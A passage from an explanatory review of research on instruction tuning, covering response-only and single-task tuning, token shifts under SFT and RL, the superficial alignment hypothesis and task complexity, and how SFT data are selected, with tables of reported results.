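The researchers then compared each model with one trained on the full pairs, using AlpacaEval win rates corrected for length. Equal quality would give 50%. The response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of the time and the untuned base model 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The instructions help, but most of the improvement over the base model doesn't depend on them.

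Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The template's role markers contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might hint at what to do, but the win rate was still 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced those words. Nearly a tenth of the answers begin by restating the question, which could give the instruction away. After GPT-4 rewrote those answers, response-tuned OLMo won 43.3% of the time, though the results varied more between training runs. The base models might also have been trained on instruction data during pre-training. The researchers can't exclude this for Llama-2, but OLMo's developers didn't intentionally include any, and the two models' results were almost the same.

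Their explanation is that a base model already connects instructions with suitable responses but gives both suitable and unsuitable responses a lower probability than other kinds of text. To test this, they drew random pairs of examples from Alpaca's training data and checked how often

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction),

where response′ is the answer to the other example's instruction. Llama-2-7B ranked the right response higher in 80.4% of cases before instruction tuning and 77.4% after it. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Chance would be 50%.

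This suggests that instruction tuning doesn't improve the match between request and answer, but the test is fairly easy. After a request for tiramisu, a tiramisu recipe is more probable than an unrelated email because it is on the same topic. The result doesn't show that a base model assigns a higher probability to a good recipe than to a bad one. The formula also compares whole responses without correcting for length, so a long correct answer can score lower than a short irrelevant one.

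### Poems, mathematics and chess

Response tuning still gives the model examples of good general answers. Hewitt and colleagues next removed those too, by training on pairs from a single narrow task. The poetry set, for example, pairs requests of the form "Write a poem called X" with famous poems. They tested the resulting models on the same general requests as before and compared them with the same LIMA-tuned models.

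| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA, responses only | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on four of the five tasks produced models that try to answer general requests. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on recipes gave a somewhat coherent answer, but began it with a hyphen, as every recipe in its training data does. The mathematics model solved problems similar to its training data in the GSM8K style. It answered most other requests in ordinary prose, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how GSM8K marks a final answer.

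These models are much worse than the LIMA-tuned ones, and they aren't good assistants if they win only 10–30% of comparisons against a weak opponent from 2024. Even so, it is surprising that training on poems improves a model's answers to other requests at all. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a developer who has tuned a model for one task shouldn't assume it will stick to that task, and should test it for safety as if it were a general chatbot.

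The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Its dataset pairs two players' ratings with the moves of a game. The researchers suspect that the model behaved this way partly because chess games begin in few ways, often with "1. e4". Training could then make a chess opening the most probable first token after any request, and once an answer has begun with "1. e4", it will most likely continue as a chess game. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the evidence that the first few tokens have a large effect on the rest. Poems and solutions to word problems begin in many different ways, so the request has more influence on how the answer starts.

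### Three hand-written rules

If so many kinds of training lead to instruction following, the necessary change may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write it down by hand. They left Llama-2-7B's weights alone and adjusted its probabilities at each step:

p(next token) ∝ p_base(next token) × p_rules(next token)

The rules give each token a score, and adding s to a token's score multiplies its weight by eˢ before the software rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. There are three rules:

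- The end-of-sequence token gains score in proportion to the length of the answer, reaching 7.5 after 125 tokens. This multiplies its weight by about 1,800.
- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score throughout. "I" gets −5, which divides its weight by about 150, and "should" gets −6, because base models often began mistaken refusals with such words. Pieces of the template's markers get −4. Some layout symbols and the exclamation mark get +1.
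- Every token already used gets −1.5, which reduces its weight to about a fifth.

The result won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned Llama, about as many as the best single-task model. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

None of the rules depends on what the user has asked. They make the model stop and keep it from repeating itself, copying the template or refusing for no reason. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues similarly found that a base model does fairly well with a repetition penalty and greedy decoding. Removing such faults probably accounts for a good part of the difference between a base model and a simple assistant.

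The rules don't reproduce instruction tuning, however. The adapted model still lost about three quarters of its comparisons, and the researchers had tuned the rules by hand on 56 instructions. They print three of its answers and concede that only one, an explanation of kickball, is really good. The answer about US state names goes on to discuss the country's population and its first European settlers.

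### Token shifts under SFT and RL

Researchers have since used Lin and colleagues' method to compare kinds of training. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models separately with SFT and with RL on reasoning problems they generated from programming contests. They then ranked each trained model's tokens using the model it had started from.

| Training | Ranked first | Ranked second or third | Ranked lower |
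|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| RL | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The SFT figures are very close to those from 2023, although the starting models had already been instruction-tuned and the data were quite different. But instead of "Thank" and "However", the tokens that SFT shifted most often included "requested", "allowed", "sequence" and "grid", which belong to the wording of the problems and solutions. This suggests that the words SFT shifts depend on the training data, and that Lin and colleagues found polite openings and disclaimers because their models' data contained them.

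After RL, the few shifted tokens included "count", "sum" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RL makes a targeted change to reasoning, while SFT also copies surface features of its data. Lists of frequent words are weak evidence for this interpretation, since "count" and "sum" are common in any solution to a counting problem. The difference in the number of shifted tokens is much clearer.

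*Sparse but Critical* reports the same contrast for models trained directly from a base model. It compares the base and trained models' probabilities for all plausible next tokens, so it also detects changes that leave the top-ranked token in place. With one RL method, the difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions, and with a more restrictive one at more than 98%. SFT changed many more positions. Its changes were largest near the start but continued through the whole answer, and the model became more certain of its choices than the base model. This was SFT for mathematics, so the results may not describe a chat model exactly. But they do mean that SFT doesn't always produce the pattern Lin and colleagues observed in chat answers, where the shifts fade after the opening.

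### Where the network changes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the previous one's output into a new list of numbers, called a representation. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared these representations in base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 at four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

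The two versions stay very similar through most of the network. In the largest OLMo 2, a standard similarity score, on which 1 means the same structure, stays above 0.98 until layer 56 and then drops to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average representation barely differs between the versions in the earlier layers but differs greatly in the final five. Part of that jump may be due to scale, because the numbers in the representations become much larger near the end of both versions.

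The weights change in a similar pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves, the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, changed about twice as much in the last layer of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as in its early layers. The model's prediction of the next token also forms in the last layers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, predictions read directly from the first 50 layers were almost always wrong, and accuracy rose steeply only in the last 14. The larger weight change in the last layer therefore fits the evidence that SFT mostly alters which continuation the model picks.

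But the layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also trained one part of the network at a time using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 37.5% on GSM8K when they trained only a block of middle layers, compared with 28% when they spread the additions over all layers. The smallest model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last fifth of the layers, compared with 19% for all layers. The advantage of training the middle layers was only about three points in the larger models. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they compare the best of several blocks with a single baseline.

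The researchers also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions, which should have been the most direct test of each block's importance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Zhao, Gong and colleagues see a consistent trend across models and datasets, but these differences are too small to show which layers are responsible for instruction following.

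## Does it teach new skills or make existing ones easier to reach?

After instruction tuning, a model solves problems that its base model gets wrong. Either the training taught it something, or the base model already had the ability and rarely used it. Zhao, Gong and colleagues describe the second view, that SFT draws out abilities from pre-training and adds little knowledge, as the dominant one among researchers. Much of the evidence for it comes from chat prompts, where style matters a lot. Results are more mixed on tests with checkable answers.

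### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several projects trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked this by training their own imitators. They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

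About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. But the imitators scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower, on tests of multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), short Python programs (HumanEval) and factual questions answerable from Wikipedia (Natural Questions). Using a larger base model improved these scores, while adding more imitation data did not.

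Training on one narrow task worked better. ChatGPT generated 6,000 short factual questions with answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, and the LLaMA models trained on these improved their scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | LLaMA-13B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
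| 6,000 short factual pairs | 22 | 27 |

The broad training did change the models' style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model also used one 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% of cases in which ChatGPT used a list again on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but the content was wrong throughout. A crowd worker without expertise in the subject could easily miss the errors.

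Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to extract them. The flat benchmark scores support this, but the Natural Questions figures are hard to interpret because that benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a short reference. A model may lose points for wordiness after learning to chat, or gain points by learning to reply in three words without learning any new facts. The researchers attribute the losses to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

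Recent SFT sets such as Rufus-Air's also have hundreds of times as many tokens as the study used, so its results can't show what a set of that size would teach.

A modest amount of imitation training still does little for some tasks. *How2Everything* (2026) reports a test in which models write step-by-step procedures and score points for avoiding critical failures. SFT on how-to answers moved the base versions of Qwen3-4B from 32.0 to 33.1, Qwen3-8B from 35.5 to 35.2 and OLMo-3-7B from 24.9 to 26.1. It lowered the instruction-tuned versions' scores, with OLMo-3-7B falling from 30.2 to 22.1. *How2Everything* suggests this is probably because SFT trains a model to imitate one answer, while the test accepts any procedure that works, so copying more answers doesn't reliably remove critical mistakes.

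### More examples, fewer mistakes

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how accuracy changes as the number of SFT examples grows. They trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on one kind of task at a time: grade-school mathematics, coding, instruction following, or "multi-hop" questions, which require using one fact to find another. One such question is which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*.

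The sets ranged from 100 examples to 10,000 or more, depending on what was available. For every task, accuracy rose roughly as a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task. If b is 5, ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Each curve also has only a handful of measured points, so other formulas might fit equally well. More importantly, accuracy was still rising after thousands of examples, whereas the ratings of LIMA-style chat models had levelled off. The mathematics scores followed a similar trend on GSM1k, a private test, so the Llama-3 model had not simply memorised GSM8K's test problems.

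Pre-training still mattered a lot. The model that started with the better score on a task stayed ahead at every training set size, and larger models gained more from extra examples than smaller models did.

The researchers also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from the task itself. GPT-4o judged which answers were better, using LIMA's grading prompt.

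| Test | Accuracy, general pairs | Accuracy, task pairs | Judge preferred general | Judge preferred task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge almost always preferred the model that was wrong far more often. GSM8K's solutions are terse and end in hash signs and a number, which probably counted against them because the judge's prompt was designed for chat. On multi-hop questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so the problem doesn't affect every task.

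Raghavendra and colleagues then asked what kinds of mistakes the extra examples removed. They collected the wrong answers from Llama-3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 and all available examples, and had GPT-4o check each for errors in format, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. One answer could have several kinds of error. Format had largely stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set. The researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

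This is good evidence that SFT can improve a model's accuracy beyond what a small set achieves, but weaker evidence that SFT creates the ability to reason. "Format" here meant a specific template of sub-questions, answers and a delimiter, so a habit such as splitting a problem into smaller steps would count as reasoning. In the nudging experiments, inserting a few words like "So, let's" was enough to turn a wrong answer into a correct one. Extra SFT examples might likewise make the model apply an existing skill more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively.

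### Teaching new facts

Facts are easier to test than skills, because researchers can choose ones that didn't exist during pre-training. Raghavendra and colleagues assembled Facts100, 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's knowledge ends. Each event has a direct question and a multi-hop one. For example, the direct question might be who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multi-hop question who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

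The experiment compared the base model with a version first trained on 2,700 older questions, each with an answer that recalls the relevant fact and then reasons from it. It introduced the news either through SFT on the direct questions or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| Condition | Base: direct | Base: multi-hop | Trained to reason: direct | Trained to reason: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
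| Before the news | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| SFT on the news | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| News in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after SFT are weak evidence, because the model had trained on those questions. The multi-hop scores are more informative, because none of those questions appeared in training. After SFT on the news, they rose from 12 to 37 for the base model and from 27 to 55 for the other model. With only 100 questions, each score could be off by up to ten points, but these gains are larger than that. SFT can therefore add facts that a model can use to answer a new question. This contradicts the strictest version of the hypothesis, that all knowledge comes from pre-training, though LIMA claims only that "almost" all of it does.

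Training on the events as plain text worked less well, with multi-hop scores of 16 for the base model and 39 for the version trained to reason. So models seem to learn facts in a more usable form from question-answer pairs than from plain text, at least when the pairs use the same answer format as the test.

The model trained to reason still did better on multi-hop questions with the event in the prompt (71) than after SFT (55). Training on the older questions also helped, whether the model got the news from the prompt or from SFT. Raghavendra and colleagues interpret this as better reasoning, but part of the gain may come from familiarity with the answer format, because the model had already practised recalling an event and then working from it.

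### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from deeper changes by limiting which part of the network could change. The output layer multiplies the network's final representation of the text so far, h, by a matrix W to give each possible next token a score:

scores = W × h

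The researchers froze everything that produces h in the Llama-2 base models and adjusted only W to bring the next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the Llama-2 chat models. Adjusting W can make "To find" more likely than a heading, but it can't change how earlier layers combine the numbers in a problem. If the chat models differed from the base models only in word choice, this adjustment should have eliminated the difference.

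It removed all the harmful responses that the chat models' training had removed, and it recovered a little over half of the gain in mathematics.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, new output layer | GSM8K, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

In one test problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly added them up to $894. The chat model wrote the same subtotals and gave the correct total, $694.

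Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the change is stylistic but that reasoning requires deeper changes. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also argues that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following, because a reasoning model's token choices keep differing from an ordinary model's throughout a long answer.

The output-layer test has two weaknesses. The chat models had gone through RL as well as SFT, so the missing half of the gain may not come from instruction tuning. The test also treats a change as superficial only if it is in the last layer, but a change in an earlier layer could merely activate an existing ability, much as a prompt does by altering the activations in every layer.

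### Counting the missing information

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replaces the loose terms of the hypothesis with a quantity. A task consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches at least that score on average:

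C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model with weights θ

The difference between C(T, δ) and C(T, δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task. For example, a program that solves 70% of GSM8K's problems without a language model would have to include everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be enormous. If a suitable model were available, the program might only need to contain instructions for it. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks have a large C(T, δ) but a small C(T, δ | θ).

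No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones, whose lengths give an upper limit. They wrote programs in Python with three kinds of content:

- a prompt with a few worked examples
- a set of training examples, on which the program fine-tunes the model before using it
- a small set of additional weights from an earlier fine-tuning run

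The length of a program includes the script and this content, but not the model or standard software libraries. The researchers also used the model to compress any text in the program. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes up −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p is 1/2 and about ten if p is 1/1,000. Text the model predicts well therefore takes up almost no space.

Without help, the pre-trained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. One of them was a version of Olmo3-32B from the end of the first stage of pre-training, and a program of 4,358 bits raised its score to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, enough for at most 545 characters of plain text. The shortest programs in the study were mostly prompts, and the script for running a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt, its text took up only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes.

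545 bytes is too little to teach arithmetic and reading comprehension, so the model must have been able to solve most of these problems already. This also affects how to interpret the power law. If a short prompt can raise a base model from below 30% to 72%, a fair part of what SFT adds on GSM8K could be easier access to an existing skill. But the models differ, so the figures don't show how large that part was in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment.

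Other tasks needed longer programs. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Reaching the best score on IFEval, the closest of the three tasks to ordinary instruction tuning, took more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) with every model, perhaps because a model has to learn many separate conventions about what counts as obeying a constraint.

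### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurement on Olmo3-7B at different stages of training. With random weights, the model scored no higher than 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried. After pre-training, its best score was 67.6%, which required a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought little further improvement. The pattern on IFEval was similar, and there the model needed a program of about 25 million bits before post-training.

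They conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, they write that short programs support the intuition that post-training adds little new information.

This comparison calls for caution because post-training for these models included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval. A model already trained for a test needs less help from a program, whatever it learned in pre-training. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect, and they also tested the models on translation and on logical relations between sentences.

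The comparison also covers much more than instruction tuning, since post-training included preference training and RL. Between the first stage of pre-training and post-training, Olmo3-7B trained on another 150 billion tokens, and SmolLM3, the other model in the comparison, trained on another 3.2 trillion. The result therefore reflects all the training after the first stage, and instruction tuning may account for only a small part of it.

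The highest scores rose as well. For SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and the best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. The programs tried on the pre-trained version included full fine-tuning on 395,000 mathematics examples, and none came close to 82.8%. If later training had only made existing skills easier to reach, extensive fine-tuning on the task should have reached them too. The later stages apparently added to the model's mathematical ability, though the cause may have been the 3.2 trillion tokens rather than the example answers.

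Some of the program lengths are probably far too high. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). That is about the size of the whole model, so the program must have stored a complete set of retrained weights. A program that stored the compressed training examples and repeated the training should need only around 30 million bits. Post-training does reduce complexity for these methods, but the size of the drop depends on how well the researchers compressed their programs.

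### What a short program can't show

Defenders of the hypothesis can use task complexity to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Steady improvement with more examples doesn't mean that the skill was absent at the start, because a model might need only a few hundred bytes to reach 72% and many more for each further point. The data fit this account, since a program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

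Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to Chen and colleagues. They retrained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, which produced long programs with low accuracy. The output layer of a model this size contains more than 100 million numbers, yet a short prompt did better. They see no reason to count an ability as already present only if changing the last layer can bring it out. This is a fair objection to using the output layer as the boundary, but it doesn't explain what the deeper changes in the Llama-2 chat models consisted of. The bakery problem could still be a case of improved arithmetic.

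The new definition also makes the hypothesis weaker. The hypothesis is now only that "many" tasks require a "relatively small" program for a "relatively high" score, and the researchers choose not to set any of these thresholds. One task that needs a lot of post-training data therefore can't refute it. No one can yet measure C(T, δ) without a model, so the amount of information in the model remains unknown.

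A deeper problem is that a short program can still teach a model something new. The measure doesn't account for how long a program runs or how much work went into finding it. A program containing the rules of chess and a procedure for learning from games against itself is short, but if it runs long enough, it can turn a network with random weights into an expert player. The 545-byte result is convincing because the program was so short and, if it was a prompt, involved no training. The same argument is less convincing for programs that fine-tune the model, because some of the skill could come from the training.

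*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim based on small training sets. It describes SFT on 1,000 examples that raised a model's reasoning scores to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It argues that this training "teaches the model to format its existing reasoning ability", and that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pre-training didn't supply. The small number of examples makes this explanation plausible for this model, but it doesn't support the general limit, because an experiment with 1,000 examples can't show what millions of examples or a long period of RL would fail to teach.

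### The right form with the wrong answers

Another way to separate form from skill is to train a model on answers that have the right form but are wrong. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, did this with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model. Some of their training examples were three lines long. In one, the problem is to add 655 and 115, and both the thinking section and the final answer give the sum as 26.

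After SFT, the researchers trained the model with RL on all of GSM8K's training problems and their correct answers. They counted a test problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

| SFT before RL | GSM8K after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| GSM8K's correct solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight short sums, all correct | 60.9% |
| Eight short sums, all wrong | 69.3% |

Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model mathematics, but they did show it where to put its reasoning and final answer, which was apparently what RL needed to work well. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form from SFT and finds the reasoning through RL. The model scored eight points higher after training on wrong sums than on correct ones, but with such tiny sets the difference may well be chance. The gap between 35% without SFT and the results with it is much more reliable, because every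 kind of SFT they tried beat using none.

SFT also affected more than the form of the model's answers. Before any RL, the model scored 43.6% after training on GSM8K's correct solutions, but only 13.8% on average when every solution contained an error in the reasoning, the answer or both. It had evidently learned some of the faulty content. RL then raised the average to about 60%. Example answers can therefore change how well a model reasons, at least for the worse, even if later training makes up for it. These results come from one small model and one benchmark of fairly easy problems.

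### Questions and answers in pre-training

Developers of recent base models often mix instruction-response pairs into pre-training, but they rarely say how many.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, measured the effect on a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They continued training from one late pre-training checkpoint in two separate runs of 50,000 updates. Both runs used the same kinds of natural text, but one also included 7% instruction data.

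| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval (programs) | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.2 | 57.8 |

The 16-point gain on GSM8K is close to the 19 points that all of Meta's chat training added to Llama-2-7B in Chen and colleagues' test. Yet developers would call both versions of the Bilibili model base models. At the model's usual batch size, 7% of the data is about 14 billion tokens, far more than LIMA's 750,000. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as inflated benchmark scores. It could also be real learning, since 14 billion tokens of questions and answers can contain many facts and worked problems, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

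A small share of instruction data in pre-training can be enough for basic instruction following. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model that fills in missing words, with instruction data making up 2.5% of its pre-training data. The model followed instructions to some extent without any tuning or examples in the prompt.

When a prompt or a small SFT set brings out a skill in a recent base model, the skill may come from ordinary text, or from thousands of similar question-answer pairs the model saw a few weeks earlier. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing checkpoints from the end of the first stage, before Olmo3's developers deliberately added instruction data. This meant that they counted the intermediate stages as part of the change after pre-training.

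Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether it matters at what stage a model is trained on such data. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the tokens were questions with reasoned answers, from a large varied set, a smaller set of higher quality, or both. All the models then went through SFT on reasoning examples.

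| Question-answer data in pre-training | Average score before SFT | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | – |
| None, with twice as much SFT | – | 34.0 |
| Small high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The two columns use different tests, and those after SFT were harder, so the lower numbers there don't mean that SFT made the models worse. The model without early question-answer pairs still scored below all the others even with twice the SFT data. The gap remained after RL, when the model trained on both sets averaged 56.7, compared with 37.9 for the model trained on neither.

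Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT can't make up for a weak foundation, which agrees with the view that pre-training determines most of what a model can do. But the pre-training data that made the difference was itself question-answer data, of the kind developers also use for SFT. The amounts also differed, with about 200 billion tokens of early data against 4.8 million examples in the SFT stage, or twice that for the model that was meant to catch up. That model was only 3.3 points behind the one that had seen the small high-quality set. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that models learn skills from question-answer pairs at any stage if there are enough of them.

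In one of the study's comparisons, SFT does seem to reveal a skill the model already had. Adding the small high-quality set to the large one in pre-training made no difference to the average score before SFT, but the model pre-trained on both was 4.3 points ahead afterwards. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect that SFT unlocks. Some of the gap may come from the harder tests used after SFT, which added problems from the AIME competition, where long reasoning probably helps more. SFT also used the same high-quality set, so the model pre-trained on both was training on familiar examples.

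## What makes a training set of questions and answers good?

LIMA's ablations suggested that its 1,000 examples worked because the answers were filtered and the prompts were varied. But researchers who call instruction data "high-quality" may mean that the answers are correct, that the prompts are varied, that the answers have a suitable length and style, or that the answers fit the model being trained, meaning that the model already assigns them fairly high probability.

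A question-answer pair can be good in one respect and bad in another. If the question is "Which cheese goes into tiramisu?", the answer "Mascarpone" is correct, but thousands of answers this short would train a model to be curt. Three friendly paragraphs on why the cheese is ricotta have the style of a good assistant but are wrong. An answer in the vocabulary of dairy chemistry might be correct and detailed but poorly suited to a small model, and one with facts absent from the pre-training data carries a separate risk. The set as a whole also needs variety, so ten thousand flawless tiramisu recipes would be poor training data for a general assistant.

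### Scoring by a judge model

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the filtering that LIMA's researchers had done largely by hand. They had ChatGPT score the accuracy of the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 machine-written pairs from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 pairs that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA models on them with Alpaca's original settings. The smaller dataset cut training time for the 7-billion-parameter model from 80 minutes to 14.

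GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, and on each set it rated the model trained on the selected pairs higher than the one trained on all of them. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the selected pairs won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33.

On benchmarks with checkable answers, the same 13-billion-parameter models hardly differed. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

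| Test | Selected 9,229 | Random 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 34.4 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval | 15.9 | 15.2 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | 46.1 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

Training on the selected pairs gave slightly higher scores than training on random ones on all four tests, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference there is about one problem. Training on the full set gave the best MMLU score. Most of the gain in GPT-4's ratings therefore seems to be in how the answers read, though selecting pairs did shorten training.

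### Combining quality, complexity and diversity

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, argued that a single score per pair isn't enough. Their method, DEITA, has four steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 sample instructions five times, making it more complex each time. It then scores all six versions side by side, because it tends to give nearly everything the same score when it sees examples one at a time. The same procedure, applied to responses, produces quality scores.
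2. Two small models learn to predict these scores, so that ChatGPT doesn't have to grade the whole pool.
3. Each pair in the pool gets a complexity score and a quality score. The program multiplies the two and sorts the pool by the result.
4. The program goes down the list and skips any pair too similar to one it has already taken, judging similarity by a model's internal representations.

DEITA selected 6,000 pairs from a pool of about 300,000. LLaMA-13B scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a benchmark graded by GPT-4, after training on those pairs, and 5.84 after training on 6,000 random pairs. Pairs selected with the AlpaGasus method led to a score of 5.61, lower than random selection, but cost limited that method to choosing from a sample of 50,000 pairs.

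Liu and colleagues also tested simpler criteria on this pool and on a weaker one of 100,000 pairs. One was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is higher when a model assigns the tokens of a text lower probability.

| 6,000 pairs chosen by | MT-Bench, better pool | MT-Bench, weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
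| Highest quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Highest complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |

Filtering helps more when the pool contains more bad examples. In the weaker pool, taking the longest responses did almost as well as using the trained quality scorer, which suggests that the scorer was partly measuring length or that GPT-4 favored longer responses. Selecting the responses with the highest perplexity did badly because they were usually very short.

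DEITA also raised average scores on four multiple-choice tests compared with random selection, but the gains varied by base model. With 10,000 pairs, LLaMA-1-13B gained 4.1 points, mostly from a 13-point jump on MMLU. LLaMA-2-13B gained 1.4 points, all from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Two of its other three scores fell, and its MMLU score barely changed. Mistral-7B scored higher on all four tests with 6,000 selected pairs than with 10,000 random ones. These tests don't use a model judge, so part of DEITA's advantage doesn't depend on one.

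### Simply taking the longest answers

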